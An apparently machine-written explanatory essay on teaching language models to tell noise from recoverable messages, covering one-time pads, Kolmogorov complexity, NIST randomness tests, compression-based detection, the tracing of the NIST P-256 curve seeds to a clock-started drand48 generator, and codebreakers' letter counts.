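# Teaching Language Models to Recognize Inputs That Contain No Recoverable Message

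## What it means for an input to hold no recoverable message

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many now also accept sound and pictures. People often give an assistant something they cannot read themselves, such as a line of odd characters from a log file, and ask what it means. Sometimes there is nothing to read. The right reply is then something like "I see no message here", but models often give a different one. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in randomly generated number series, and the models frequently described patterns that the numbers did not fit.

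Whether training can change that depends on what the right reply would mean, and several quite different statements pass for it. A real string helps to pull them apart:

`C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90`

This is the "seed" of P-256, one of a family of elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. A common kind of digital signature is based on such curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) prints the seed as an example of the numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. For years the best story about these numbers was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People therefore had reason to think the string came from a sentence, and they tried to find it.

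The string is in hexadecimal, which writes numbers with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and then A to F. Two such digits make a byte, and a public table named ASCII assigns letters to bytes. In that table, 48 45 4C 4C 4F is HELLO. Hexadecimal and ASCII are both encodings, which are rules for rewriting information in another form. They involve no secret, so anyone who recognises the rule can undo it. Decoding the seed as ASCII turns only six of its twenty bytes into printable characters (6, j, f, x, & and ~). Twenty random bytes would give about seven. The seed is therefore not English written in ASCII, but this rules out only one possible reading.

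A cipher adds a secret key, which converts between the readable message (the plaintext) and its encrypted form (the ciphertext). NIST's glossary describes encryption as a transformation that "conceals the data's original meaning", and its entry for plaintext includes the phrase "intelligible data that has meaning". The glossary doesn't specify to whom the data must be intelligible, and most of the difficulty with the phrase "no message" comes from that omission.

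### Five inputs that can look alike

Random output, such as a record of dice rolls or the numbers from a random number generator, is the clearest case because nobody ever put a message in it. Ordinary files contain plenty of it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, gives the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys.

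Strong ciphers are designed to make a message look like random text to anyone who lacks the key. Letter frequencies and repeated words, which would give a weak cipher away, leave no usable trace in the ciphertext. The recipient, who has the key, can still read the message.

Damage can lead to the same place. A recording that static has swamped, or a disk sector that someone has overwritten, once held a message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that from the codebreaker's side a cipher is almost identical to a noisy communication line, since in both cases something has scrambled the message and the receiver has to work backwards. The main differences he saw were that a cipher usually scrambles in a more complex way, and that its key usually comes from a finite set of possibilities, while noise keeps arriving, in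 effect from an infinite set. That second difference matters a good deal in practice. An encrypted message comes back as soon as somebody finds the key. For a message that noise has destroyed there is no key to find. (Light damage is another matter. Language repeats itself enough that a reader can fill in a few missing letters.)

Meaningless text can be made to look meaningful by giving it structure. A hoaxer can fill pages with an invented script whose "words" have plausible lengths and recur at plausible intervals, and a program can generate letters at the frequencies found in English. Such text is visibly not random, but that doesn't mean it contains a message.

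The last case is a readable message in an unfamiliar form, such as 48 45 4C 4C 4F to a person who has never seen ASCII codes, a page of shorthand, or a letter in a language that rarely appears in a model's training text. The message is complete, and reading it requires no secret. A model that has learned to dismiss odd-looking input will do the most harm in this case.

### Recoverable by whom?

The one-time pad is the standard example of a message that exists but cannot be recovered without the key. The sender and receiver share a key that is truly random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender encrypts by adding each key letter to the corresponding message letter, starting again at A after Z, and the receiver decrypts by subtracting. Suppose someone intercepts the ciphertext EQNVZ and tries two keys.

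| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | E (4) | Q (16) | N (13) | V (21) | Z (25) |
| First key | X (23) | M (12) | C (2) | K (10) | L (11) |
| Ciphertext minus first key | H (7) | E (4) | L (11) | L (11) | O (14) |
| Second key | T (19) | Q (16) | U (20) | R (17) | I (8) |
| Ciphertext minus second key | L (11) | A (0) | T (19) | E (4) | R (17) |

The ciphertext EQNVZ decrypts to HELLO with the key XMCKL and to LATER with the key TQURI. There are 26⁵ (11,881,376) possible keys, and each decrypts it to a different five-letter string. Trying every key, which can break a weak cipher, therefore produces every possible five-letter string here, with nothing to show which is the original message, and more computing power doesn't help.

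Shannon put this in terms of probability. Write M for a message and E for the intercepted ciphertext. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) / P(E).

With a one-time pad, every ciphertext E is equally likely whatever the message M was, so P(E given M) equals P(E). By Bayes' theorem, P(M given E) then equals P(M), which means that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change what the interceptor believes about the message. Shannon called this condition perfect secrecy.

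A footnote in the same paper addresses a purist's objection that the interceptor at least learns that somebody sent a message. Shannon's answer was to include a "blank", meaning "no message", among the possible messages and encrypt it like any other. Suppose the two correspondents have agreed that XXXXX is their blank. The key HTQYC turns EQNVZ into XXXXX, so the same five letters could now be a greeting, a postponement or no message. If the correspondents send blanks on nine days out of ten, the chance that EQNVZ is a blank is 90% both before and after the interceptor sees it. A model that answered "no message" to every intercept would be right 90% of the time without using the input.

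Unlike one-time pads, most ciphers in daily use reuse a short key. Past a certain length of ciphertext, called the unicity distance, only one sensible reading is left. The ciphertext then determines the message, and only the amount of work needed to find it keeps it secret. A 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A message that is unreadable with today's methods and machines may become readable later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack, found with a Claude model, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack works only against a version with fewer than the normal number of scrambling rounds and affects no system in use. A second attack in the same post significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

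Classical information theory has no room for the amount of work, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out. Their opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's measure these messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans. For a person staring at the ciphertext they carry none. Xu and colleagues repair this by first listing the prediction methods that the solver can actually use, a set they call V. Let Y be the opponent's plans and X the intercepted text. Take whichever method in V is best at predicting Y without seeing X, and measure its average surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Then do the same for the best method that does see X. The difference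 is the usable information:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y, without X) − H_V(Y, given X).

If V contains only ways of reading ordinary language, this quantity is near zero for the ciphertext and larger for the same text after decryption. Computation has therefore created usable information, which is impossible in the classical theory because processing a text cannot add to the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues also show that enlarging V never raises the average surprise, since a solver with more methods can ignore the extra ones. The measure is limited here because it averages over many pairs of texts and plans. It gives a value for a class of intercepts read by a class of solvers, but not for a single string.

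Solvers differ in what they already know as well as in computing power. Muchnik (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity and cryptography*, looked for a message that lets a reader who already has one text, *a*, reconstruct a second text, *b*, while giving an eavesdropper without *a* no information about *b*. Such a message exists as long as *a* and *b* are not too simple. The one-time pad is a familiar example, with the key as *a*. Shared context does something similar in everyday messages. Only a reader who already knows the place can tell where to go from "The usual place, at six."

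Randomness turns out to depend on the observer in the same way. A pseudorandom generator takes a short secret starting value and stretches it, by a fixed procedure, into a long output that no feasible test can tell from random. In the formal definition that Finzi and colleagues give, one runs a test on the generator's outputs and on truly random strings and compares how often it answers "yes" to each. As the starting value gets longer, the gap between those two rates must shrink faster than one over any power of its length. A person who holds the starting value, on the other hand, can predict every digit. Cryptographers want the ciphertext of a good modern cipher to pass for random in the same sense. If it does, a model without the key has essentially no way of telling an encrypted letter from dice rolls by looking at the bytes, and a model that managed it reliably would have found a weakness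 in the cipher. (File names, headers and the circumstances in which a file turned up are another matter, and often give the game away.)

A message is recoverable from an input if a specified solver, with specified knowledge and computing power, could read it from that input. For example, HELLO is recoverable from EQNVZ for anyone who has the right sheet of the one-time pad. Whether it is recoverable has no answer until the solver is specified.

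### Four claims that sound alike

When every attempt to read a string fails, a person or a model might say "I could not read this", "nobody could read this", "this has no message" or "this is random". We now know where the P-256 seed came from, so it shows how much these claims differ.

The people hunting for the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds had assumed that someone fed a sentence to a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint and has no practical reverse. The only way to find such a sentence is to guess it, hash the guess and compare. The hunt ended in October 2026, as Valsorda (2026), who had put up the prize money, recounts in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Three years earlier, Valsorda had asked password crackers to join in, since their work consists of guessing and hashing, and had told them to expect English phrases that mentioned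 Solinas, probably with a counter attached. A team at Anthropic found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number function, started from the computer's clock, and that no phrases were involved. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program drew bytes in groups of twenty and tried each group in turn, and the 1,842nd became the seed. Valsorda reimplemented the procedure and confirmed it.

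Strictly speaking, "This is random" was false, because a fixed procedure produced every digit and anyone can now reproduce them. "This has no message" was true, or as close to true as this kind of evidence can show. For years, people looking for a joke about a pay rise had said "I could not read this", which was accurate but didn't settle whether the digits were random or whether they held a message.

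Valsorda estimates that someone free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates after it, would have had barely 30 bits of choice, or about 2³⁰ possible outputs. The seed is 160 bits long, so the chance that one of those outputs would match it by accident is roughly one in 2¹³⁰, which is too small for the match to be a coincidence. Someone could still have encoded about six letters in those 30 bits by choosing the moment deliberately, though there is no reason to think anybody did. Even a very good account of where a string came from only limits how much message it could hold. This account is also incomplete, because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing half.

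Of the four claims, "I could not read this" is the one a model can nearly always justify, provided it did try. The claim is more useful when the model lists its attempts, because a user can check "I tried ASCII and all 25 alphabet shifts" but not a bare "I can't". A model's account of itself may still be unreliable. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, a 2026 study of mathematical problems that have no solution, separates a signal inside a model for whether it has registered that the problem is unsolvable from a signal for whether it will say so, and finds that the written answer typically follows the second. Noise may not behave like a contradictory algebra problem, but if a similar split exists, a confident reading of a string would be poor evidence that the model found anything in it.

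The claim that nobody could read a message requires either a proof or a judgement about the state of the art. Such a proof exists for the one-time pad, but it holds only if the users followed the pad's rules. Nothing in EQNVZ shows that they did, or that they used a pad at all, since a simple alphabet shift can produce five letters that look the same. If a user tells a model that a file is AES ciphertext and that the key is gone, the model can reasonably say that no publicly known method will open it today. The evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from the user's account and published cryptography, rather than from the file's bytes.

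The other two claims, "this is random" and "this has no message", are about how the string was produced. Inspection can refute the first by finding a pattern too strong for chance and the second by reading the message, but it cannot establish either. To establish them, a model needs evidence of the string's origin, such as an account from a user who watched the dice fall, documentation for the program that wrote the file, or occasionally a procedure that regenerates the string exactly, as drand48 and a clock reading did for the seed. The search for that procedure began with the published strings themselves, so a person does not always have to supply evidence of origin from outside.

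From here on, a noise verdict is the judgement that an input holds no *recoverable* message for a stated or understood solver. This is a weaker claim than "there is no message". A solver without the pad who gives a noise verdict on EQNVZ is therefore correct, even though the sender wrote HELLO. This result looks odd at first, but it is worth accepting because the definition gives the model a claim it can get right. Someone can test the claim that, without a key and with the usual methods, nothing in the input is readable.

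### Two errors and an abstention

A false noise verdict is a noise verdict on an input that holds a recoverable message. For example, a model might call 48 45 4C 4C 4F meaningless, though it is "HELLO" in hexadecimal ASCII. The user may then discard a message that matters. An invented decoding is a reading presented as the content of an input that does not support it. Jim Sanborn, who made the encrypted sculpture Kryptos at CIA headquarters, has received invented decodings from members of the public who were confident they had solved it.

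A decoding can be invented even when the input contains a message. Someone who reads the ciphertext EQNVZ as LATER without having the key has invented a decoding. Someone who reads it as HELLO without the key has also invented one, even though HELLO is what the sender wrote, because the ciphertext supports HELLO no better than LATER. The second guesser will do no better than the first on the next ciphertext, but a test that only compared answers with the truth would count the HELLO guess as a success.

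The third option is abstention, which means giving neither a reading nor a noise verdict.

| | Model gives a reading | Model gives a noise verdict | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input holds a recoverable message | Correct if the input supports the reading; otherwise an invented decoding | False noise verdict | No false statement, but the message stays unread |
| Input holds no recoverable message | Invented decoding | Correct | No false statement, but the user may go on searching |

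Research on models that decline to answer often merges the last two columns. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on unanswerable questions and uses another model to judge the replies. That judge is instructed to count both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the question as abstention. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model holds back from a bad answer. Applied to strings, however, it would give the same mark to "this is noise" and "I can't tell", though only the first can be a false noise verdict. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, does separate whether a query has an answer from how confident the model is in the answer it would give.

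The distinction needed here, between "no message" and "I could not read this", is very close to one studied in puzzles. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, the closest published parallel, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to use one label for a problem that is unsolvable in itself and another for a problem beyond the model's own capacity. They argue that current models confuse the two, mistake a contradiction for mere difficulty, and produce an answer anyway.

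The parallel breaks down when it comes to verifying the label. One of the puzzles that Peng and colleagues use is the game of 24, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. To certify an instance as unsolvable, a program checks that no possible expression equals 24. For mazes, the program blocks a junction that every route shares, then searches the maze to confirm that no route remains. No such check exists for a string found in a file, because there is no finite list of ciphers, languages and private arrangements between two people for a program to search. A tester who wants message-free inputs with labels beyond serious dispute therefore has to generate them at random and keep a record of having done so.

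## What randomness tests can and cannot show

Most strings that people paste into a chat window come with no record of how they were made, so the string itself is all there is to examine. Statisticians have many tests for whether a string looks random, but these tests cannot show that it contains no message, because a random-looking string can still contain one. The first source of confusion is the word "random" itself.

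### Random processes and random-looking strings

In a random process for producing bits, such as tossing a fair coin, each bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half, whatever came before. Every string of 1,000 bits, including 1,000 zeros, therefore has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. People would still doubt that 1,000 zeros came from coin tosses, because the string is so easy to describe. Its low probability can't explain the doubt, since every other string is just as improbable.

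In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made this idea precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Using a different programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A million zeros have very low complexity. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look like coin tosses but can be printed by a short program. A string is random in Kolmogorov's sense if no program much shorter than the string prints it.

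Nearly all strings are random in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a program that saves more than 20 bits. The result of 1,000 fair coin tosses is therefore almost certain to have no short description.

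No program can calculate K(x) in general. Suppose a 50,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first one with a complexity above one million. This is a contradiction, because no program under a million bits can print that string. Any program that prints x does give an upper limit, since K(x) can be no greater than that program's length. But a shorter program might still exist, and there is no general way to find out whether the candidates still running will ever stop.

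Chaitin applied the same argument to proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For any formal system that proves nothing false, a program can search through all the proofs for one that shows "K(x) is greater than L" for some string x, and then print that x. The program's length is a fixed amount plus the few bits needed to write down L, so for a large enough L the program is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print. So for any L above a threshold that depends on the system, no such proof exists for any string. The system can therefore prove only finitely many strings to be as complex as they are long, although infinitely many are.

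### Can anyone teach what nobody can prove?

Chaitin's theorem suggests an argument against training models to recognise noise at all. An input is noise only if no hidden rule produced it, and nobody can prove that about a long string. Training needs correctly labelled examples, but a label that nobody can prove is only a guess, so nobody can teach a model what noise is.

The claim about proof is true for strings beyond Chaitin's threshold. The argument goes wrong in what it builds around that claim.

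Defining noise as a string with high Kolmogorov complexity (K) equates noise with the absence of a hidden rule, but a string can be simple and hold no message, like a disk full of zeros. An encrypted novel looks random to anyone without the key, yet its complexity is well below its length, because a program could contain the compressed novel, the key and the cipher. A message encrypted with a one-time pad almost always has close to the maximum complexity, and the holder of the pad can read it. Even a machine that somehow calculated K exactly could not use it to sort messages from noise.

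Trainers also don't need the proof that the argument requires, because they normally accept a small rate of error. They train image classifiers on photographs labeled "cat" without proving that each one shows a cat. For noise, the error rate can be tiny if the label is based on how the input was made. If a good random number generator produces twenty bytes, the chance that all of them are printable ASCII characters is (95/256)²⁰, or about one in 400 million, because 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable. Most printable strings are also gibberish. Other encodings and languages make an accidental message somewhat more likely, but a trainer who labels such strings "message-free" will probably still make fewer mistakes than people who label photographs.

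The narrower objection that training can only teach a model distinctions present in the input still holds. Suppose a trainer labels dice rolls "noise" and AES ciphertext "message" without supplying keys. The model may memorise the examples, but it won't learn a rule that works on new ones, because a practical rule for separating the two would be a weakness in AES. The definition of a noise verdict used here avoids this problem by giving both inputs the same label when the solver lacks the key. A trainer can also accidentally teach the wrong distinction, because "random" training examples usually come from a pseudorandom generator, and the model may learn the quirks of a poor one.

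### What a test measures

A statistical test checks one property of a string, rather than whether the string has any short description. The tester starts with the null hypothesis that a process like fair coin tossing made the string, then calculates a number from the bits. The p-value is the probability that coin tossing would give a number at least as extreme. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 1%.

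TU Graz's slides *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022) give the standard names for the two errors a randomness test can produce. A Type I error is calling a random sequence non-random, and its probability is the threshold. A Type II error is calling a non-random sequence random. Its probability has no single value, because non-random sequences range from the output of a stuck bit to an encrypted novel, and a test that detects one well may be useless for detecting the other. The paper *Randomness Tests* adds that the threshold should be smaller when a wrong decision would have more serious consequences.

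The simplest test in common use is the frequency test, which checks whether a string has about as many ones as zeros. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits has 530 ones and 470 zeros. The difference is 60. For fair tosses the standard deviation of this difference is √1000, about 31.6, so the tester calculates

s = 60 / √1000 ≈ 1.90, and p = erfc(s / √2) ≈ 0.058,

where erfc is the function that gives the area in the two tails of a bell curve. About 6% of fair sequences are at least this lopsided, so the string passes at the 1% level. It would take 541 ones (or 541 zeros) to fail. The 0.058 is not the probability that the string is random. That would also depend on where the string came from and on how common the alternatives are there.

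Here is the same calculation for some other inputs.

| Input | Ones | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 530 of 1,000 | 1.90 | 0.058 |
| 01 repeated 500 times | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| HELLO in ASCII | 16 of 40 | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| The P-256 seed | 76 of 160 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

All four pass. HELLO is too short for the test, but many of the strings people ask about are short. Long English text in ASCII would easily fail other tests, since the first bit of every byte is 0.

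The repeated 01 shows why testers use several tests together. The best-known collection is NIST's Statistical Test Suite, usually called SP 800-22 after the document that describes it. One of its tests repeats the frequency count within blocks, and another counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same bit. Fair tosses give about 500 runs in 1,000 bits, but the repeated 01 gives 1,000, so it fails the runs test. The suite had 16 tests when NIST (2000) introduced it, and the current edition has 15.

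More tests also mean more false rejections. If 15 tests were independent and each had a threshold of 1%, a truly random string would pass all of them with probability 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86. The other 14% would fail at least one. A model that treated any failed test as a sign of a message would therefore report messages in about one set of dice rolls in seven. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, each test would need a threshold of about 0.07%, and real departures from randomness would then be harder to catch. (The real tests are not fully independent, and some produce several p-values each, so 14% is only a guide.)

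In the current edition of the NIST test suite's documentation, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) state that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator for a given use, and that testing is no substitute for cryptanalysis, which means trying to break the generator. Users have often ignored this. After a review that began in August 2021, NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, and its first stated aim was to reject the use of the suite for assessing cryptographic random number generators. It also planned to consider shorter sequences and the independence of the tests, and to improve the software.

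NIST had not started drafting the revision when it announced it in April 2022. *Testing the tests* (2025) has since listed problems for the revision to address, including imprecise probability constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the official code. NIST's download page, marked as updated in February 2026, still offers the 2010 edition and lists no software corrections after July 2014.

### Why neither a pass nor a fail settles it

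Passing a randomness test shows very little about whether a string contains a message, because good ciphertext also passes. Cryptographers would abandon a cipher whose output regularly failed these tests. If 99% of truly random strings and 99% of ciphertexts pass a test, then by Bayes' theorem a pass doesn't change the odds that a string is one rather than the other. For example, if half the random-looking files on a disk are encrypted and the rest are truly random, about half of those that pass will be encrypted.

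A better randomness test wouldn't help much, because designers of modern ciphers aim to produce ciphertext that no practical test can distinguish from random data. Testers have managed to tell some generators' output apart from random bits, but they did so by studying the particular generator, not by running a general test suite for longer.

Failing a randomness test doesn't show that a message is present either. A faulty hardware generator might produce ones 53% of the time. With 1,000 bits, its output passes the test, as in the example above. With a million bits, the same bias gives s = 60 and a p-value that is effectively zero. The string certainly didn't come from a fair process, but it still contains no message.

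Language models are also faulty generators of this kind. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models, in 237 configurations, to write random sequences of two symbols, and ran the results through the NIST tests. The average share of sequences that passed was 0.74 when the symbols were 0 and 1, and 0.46 for other pairs, such as two arbitrary words. The sequences failed because the models usually favoured one symbol clearly before the random choice was made. In general, a model gave the two symbols roughly equal probabilities (within a factor of two) at fewer than a quarter of the steps.

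The biases were consistent enough that a classifier using them and some other simple statistics could identify the exact configuration 77% of the time from 32 sequences. The sequences therefore carried information only about what had produced them. Their failure on the tests was not a sign of hidden text, because they contained none.

### Encrypted or only compressed?

Compressed files raise the same problem, because compression removes a file's regularities and leaves data that looks close to random. Anyone with ordinary software can open a ZIP archive that has no password, but an encrypted file can't be recovered without the key. A solver who confuses the two will either wrongly report the archive as noise or waste time trying to unpack ciphertext.

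A complete compressed file is usually easy to tell from an encrypted one, because compressed formats begin with a recognisable header. A ZIP archive, for example, normally starts with the bytes 50 4B. Fragments from the middle of a file are harder to classify. *EnCoD* (2020) and its follow-up, *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021), trained a classifier on how often each byte value occurs in such fragments. Encrypted data use all 256 values equally often, while compressed data deviate slightly. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on 2,048-byte fragments, but the task was much harder at 512 bytes.

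In 512 truly random bytes, each of the 256 possible values should occur twice on average, but about 35 of them will be missing by chance. Chance fluctuations this large hide the small deviations from randomness that modern compression leaves behind. In 2,048 random bytes, each value should occur eight times on average, and usually none is missing.

*EnCoD* and its follow-up both suggest that any method which looks only at byte frequencies has an inherent limit on its accuracy. A program could instead try to parse each fragment as compressed data, but according to both papers this would probably take too much computation to be practical. That concern applies to sorting large numbers of fragments. For a single file that a user cares about, the obvious step is to try decompressing it, and success is far better evidence than any frequency count.

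### Compression by a language model

A language model can serve as a much broader test for regularity than a count of bits or runs. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to compress a string x to almost exactly −log₂ Q(x) bits, where Q(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole string. For example, a 100-character English sentence takes 800 bits in ASCII, but only about 100 bits when compressed this way if the model assigns each correct character a probability of one half.

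The number of bits saved can be read much like a p-value. Coin tossing gives each string of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. To save at least k bits on a string, the model must give it a probability at least 2ᵏ times as high. The model's probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so it can do this for at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings. The chance that coin tossing produces one of them is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the tester fixed the model and the way of reading the string beforehand, a saving of 20 bits would happen by luck less than once in a million tries. For the 700 bits saved on the English sentence, the chance is at most 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is negligible.

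Compressing an input this way also gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, once the size of the model is added to the size of the compressed file. Because this is only an upper bound, a failure to compress does not show that a better method would also fail. The result is still a useful measure of what this particular model can use, similar to the "usable information" of Xu and colleagues.

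Compression with a language model cannot distinguish ciphertext from random data if the cipher's output is pseudorandom. The model compresses by predicting each next piece, and without the key, even a very good model can barely compress such output. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that if no feasible method can predict the next bit of a generator's output better than chance, then no feasible test of any kind can tell that output from random.

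Strong compression doesn't show that a string contains a message either, because it measures how well the model predicts the string. A file of zeros compresses almost to nothing. The P-256 seed might too, since it appears in the source code of widely used cryptographic software and a model may well have memorised it. Conversely, a letter in a rare language may compress poorly because the model's training data included so little of that language.

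### How the curve seeds were traced

The search for the origin of the NIST curve seeds shows what tests can contribute. A lot hung on the answer, because a hash of each seed fixes the number b in the equation of a curve,

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p).

As far as anyone knows, the curve is secure for nearly every b. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains the worry that someone could have engineered a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds, and it had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

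The frequency test could not have helped to decide between the theories. A hash of a joke produces 160 random-looking bits, and so does a clock-started generator, so the P-256 seed's p-value of 0.53 fits both equally well. The clue came from other seeds in the family. NIST published ten in all, five for curves over prime fields, such as P-256, and five for "binary" curves, which use a different kind of arithmetic. This is the seed of a binary curve, B-233:

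`74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3`

Each group of eight digits is a 32-bit word, and every one of these words begins with a digit from 0 to 7, so its top bit is zero. The same is true of the seeds for B-283, B-409 and B-571, but not of the seed for P-256, whose words begin with C, 8, 6, 1 and 8. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023) listed all of these seeds for password crackers and marked those for the binary curves as ineligible for the prize.

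*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises how an internal Claude model used the pattern of zero top bits. Claude guessed that the program had used a random number function from a 1990s C library, and wrote a scanner to check whether pieces of each seed looked like successive outputs of such a function. The pattern matched lrand48, which returns 31-bit numbers, so the top bit is always zero when they are stored in 32-bit words.

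The pattern is that at least four of the ten seeds have all five top bits equal to zero, and Anthropic puts the chance of this at one in 5,810. A random seed has five words, so the probability for a single seed is 1/32. The resulting p-value of about 0.00017 isn't conclusive, because someone who looks at ten strings for long enough can think of thousands of possible patterns, and one of them is likely to turn up by luck. The pattern was a good reason to try lrand48, but the guess still had to be tested in the rest of the work.

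The prime-curve seeds came from drand48, which reads from the same hidden 48-bit state as lrand48. At each step, the generator multiplies the state by a constant, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits. For the prime curves, the program kept only one byte from each step, so 40 of the 48 bits were missing every time. Claude recovered the missing bits with LLL, a standard algorithm for such problems. Twenty bytes make 160 bits, but there are only 2⁴⁸ possible states, so at most one random twenty-byte string in 2¹¹² would fit any state. Because each step can be reversed, Claude ran the generator back to a state of the form that the start-up function produces and read off the starting value, a time in seconds since 1970.

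All ten prime-curve seeds fit, including five from NIST and five from an earlier banking-industry standard, ANSI X9.62. They come from six clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998. Anthropic published short Python code that regenerates the seeds, and Valsorda's version does too, so readers can check the result without trusting either party's account of the search.

The account is still incomplete. One binary seed, B-163, has no explanation. The other four decode to February 1984, which makes no sense, but doubling the clock readings gives 17 April 1998. Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock. The team also traced the base points (another published constant) of six curves to a generator in FreeLIP, a mathematical library by Arjen Lenstra, but most base points remain unexplained. It is also unclear why the program skipped eleven of the 21 usable candidates in Valsorda's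 list, including candidate 876 for P-256.

Even with these gaps, the result is far stronger evidence than any passed test. At the 1% level, 99% of random strings pass, as do nearly all good ciphertexts and hashes. The generator account has to reproduce every digit of ten seeds, 1,600 bits in total. Its only adjustable parts are the six clock readings (30 bits each is plenty) and, for each seed, a 13-bit candidate number and 3 bits to identify the reading it belongs to, which add up to 340 bits. The probability that ten random seeds would fit such an account is at most 2⁻¹²⁶⁰, which is too small for any plausible number of attempts with different generators to offset.

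Knowing the seed's source also rules out one way of planting a weak curve, which passing a randomness test cannot do. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed could reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. The clock-started generator allowed barely 30 bits, which is too few for this method.

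## How codebreakers tell a true reading from a coincidence

The clock-and-generator account of the curve seeds is convincing because it reproduces 1,600 bits with only about 340 adjustable ones. Codebreakers judge a proposed reading of a cipher in a similar way. A sensible sentence is worthless as evidence if the method could get one out of any string, but luck is a poor explanation when a method that allows few choices produces a long, sensible text. The main difficulty is counting those choices honestly.

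### First counts

Codebreakers usually begin by counting letters. In ordinary English, about one letter in eight is an E, and fewer than one in a thousand is a Z. A transposition cipher keeps the letters of the message and changes only their order, so E is still the most common letter in the ciphertext. A simple substitution cipher replaces every E with one letter, every T with another, and so on, so some letter will be about as common as E was in the message, but it probably won't be E.

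The blog Languagehat describes how solvers deciphered an old letter by a writer named Perwich. Most letters in the text occurred about as often as in normal English, which pointed to a transposition. The exception was Q, which occurred eight times, six of them towards the right-hand margin. The solvers concluded that Perwich had probably filled out the lines with meaningless letters. They then worked out that the text had 20 columns and rearranged these until words appeared.

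In the early 1920s the American codebreaker William Friedman reduced the whole letter count to one number, the index of coincidence. It is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. For a text of N letters, of which n_A are As, n_B are Bs and so on,

IC = [n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1) + … + n_Z(n_Z − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

If all 26 letters are equally common, the index is about 1/26, or 0.038. English has an index of about 0.067, because its common letters produce many matching pairs. Renaming the letters or moving them around doesn't change how many pairs match, so simple substitution and transposition both leave the index at 0.067. A cipher that keeps changing its substitution lowers the index. The Vigenère cipher, for example, shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword, and with a long keyword the index falls most of the way to 0.038.

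An index near 0.038 therefore rules out English in a simple substitution or transposition, if the text is long enough. For 100 random letters the standard deviation of the index is about 0.003, so the gap between English and random text is about ten standard deviations. For 20 letters the gap is only two. The index is useless on very short strings. For example, HELLO has an index of 0.1, well above English, and EQNVZ has an index of zero.

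An index of coincidence near 0.067 rules out evenly distributed random letters, but a program that draws letters at English frequencies produces text with the same index and no message. The Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in a script that nobody has read, also has very uneven letter frequencies.

More detailed counts can rule out more possibilities. The *Liber Primus* is a book of runes that an anonymous group, Cicada 3301, published in 2014, and most of it remains unread. According to artwaste.land's *One Bit of Structure*, its unsolved pages use all 29 runes equally often and look random except that a rune follows itself only 86 times in 12,955 chances. Shuffling the same runes gives about 447 such doubles.

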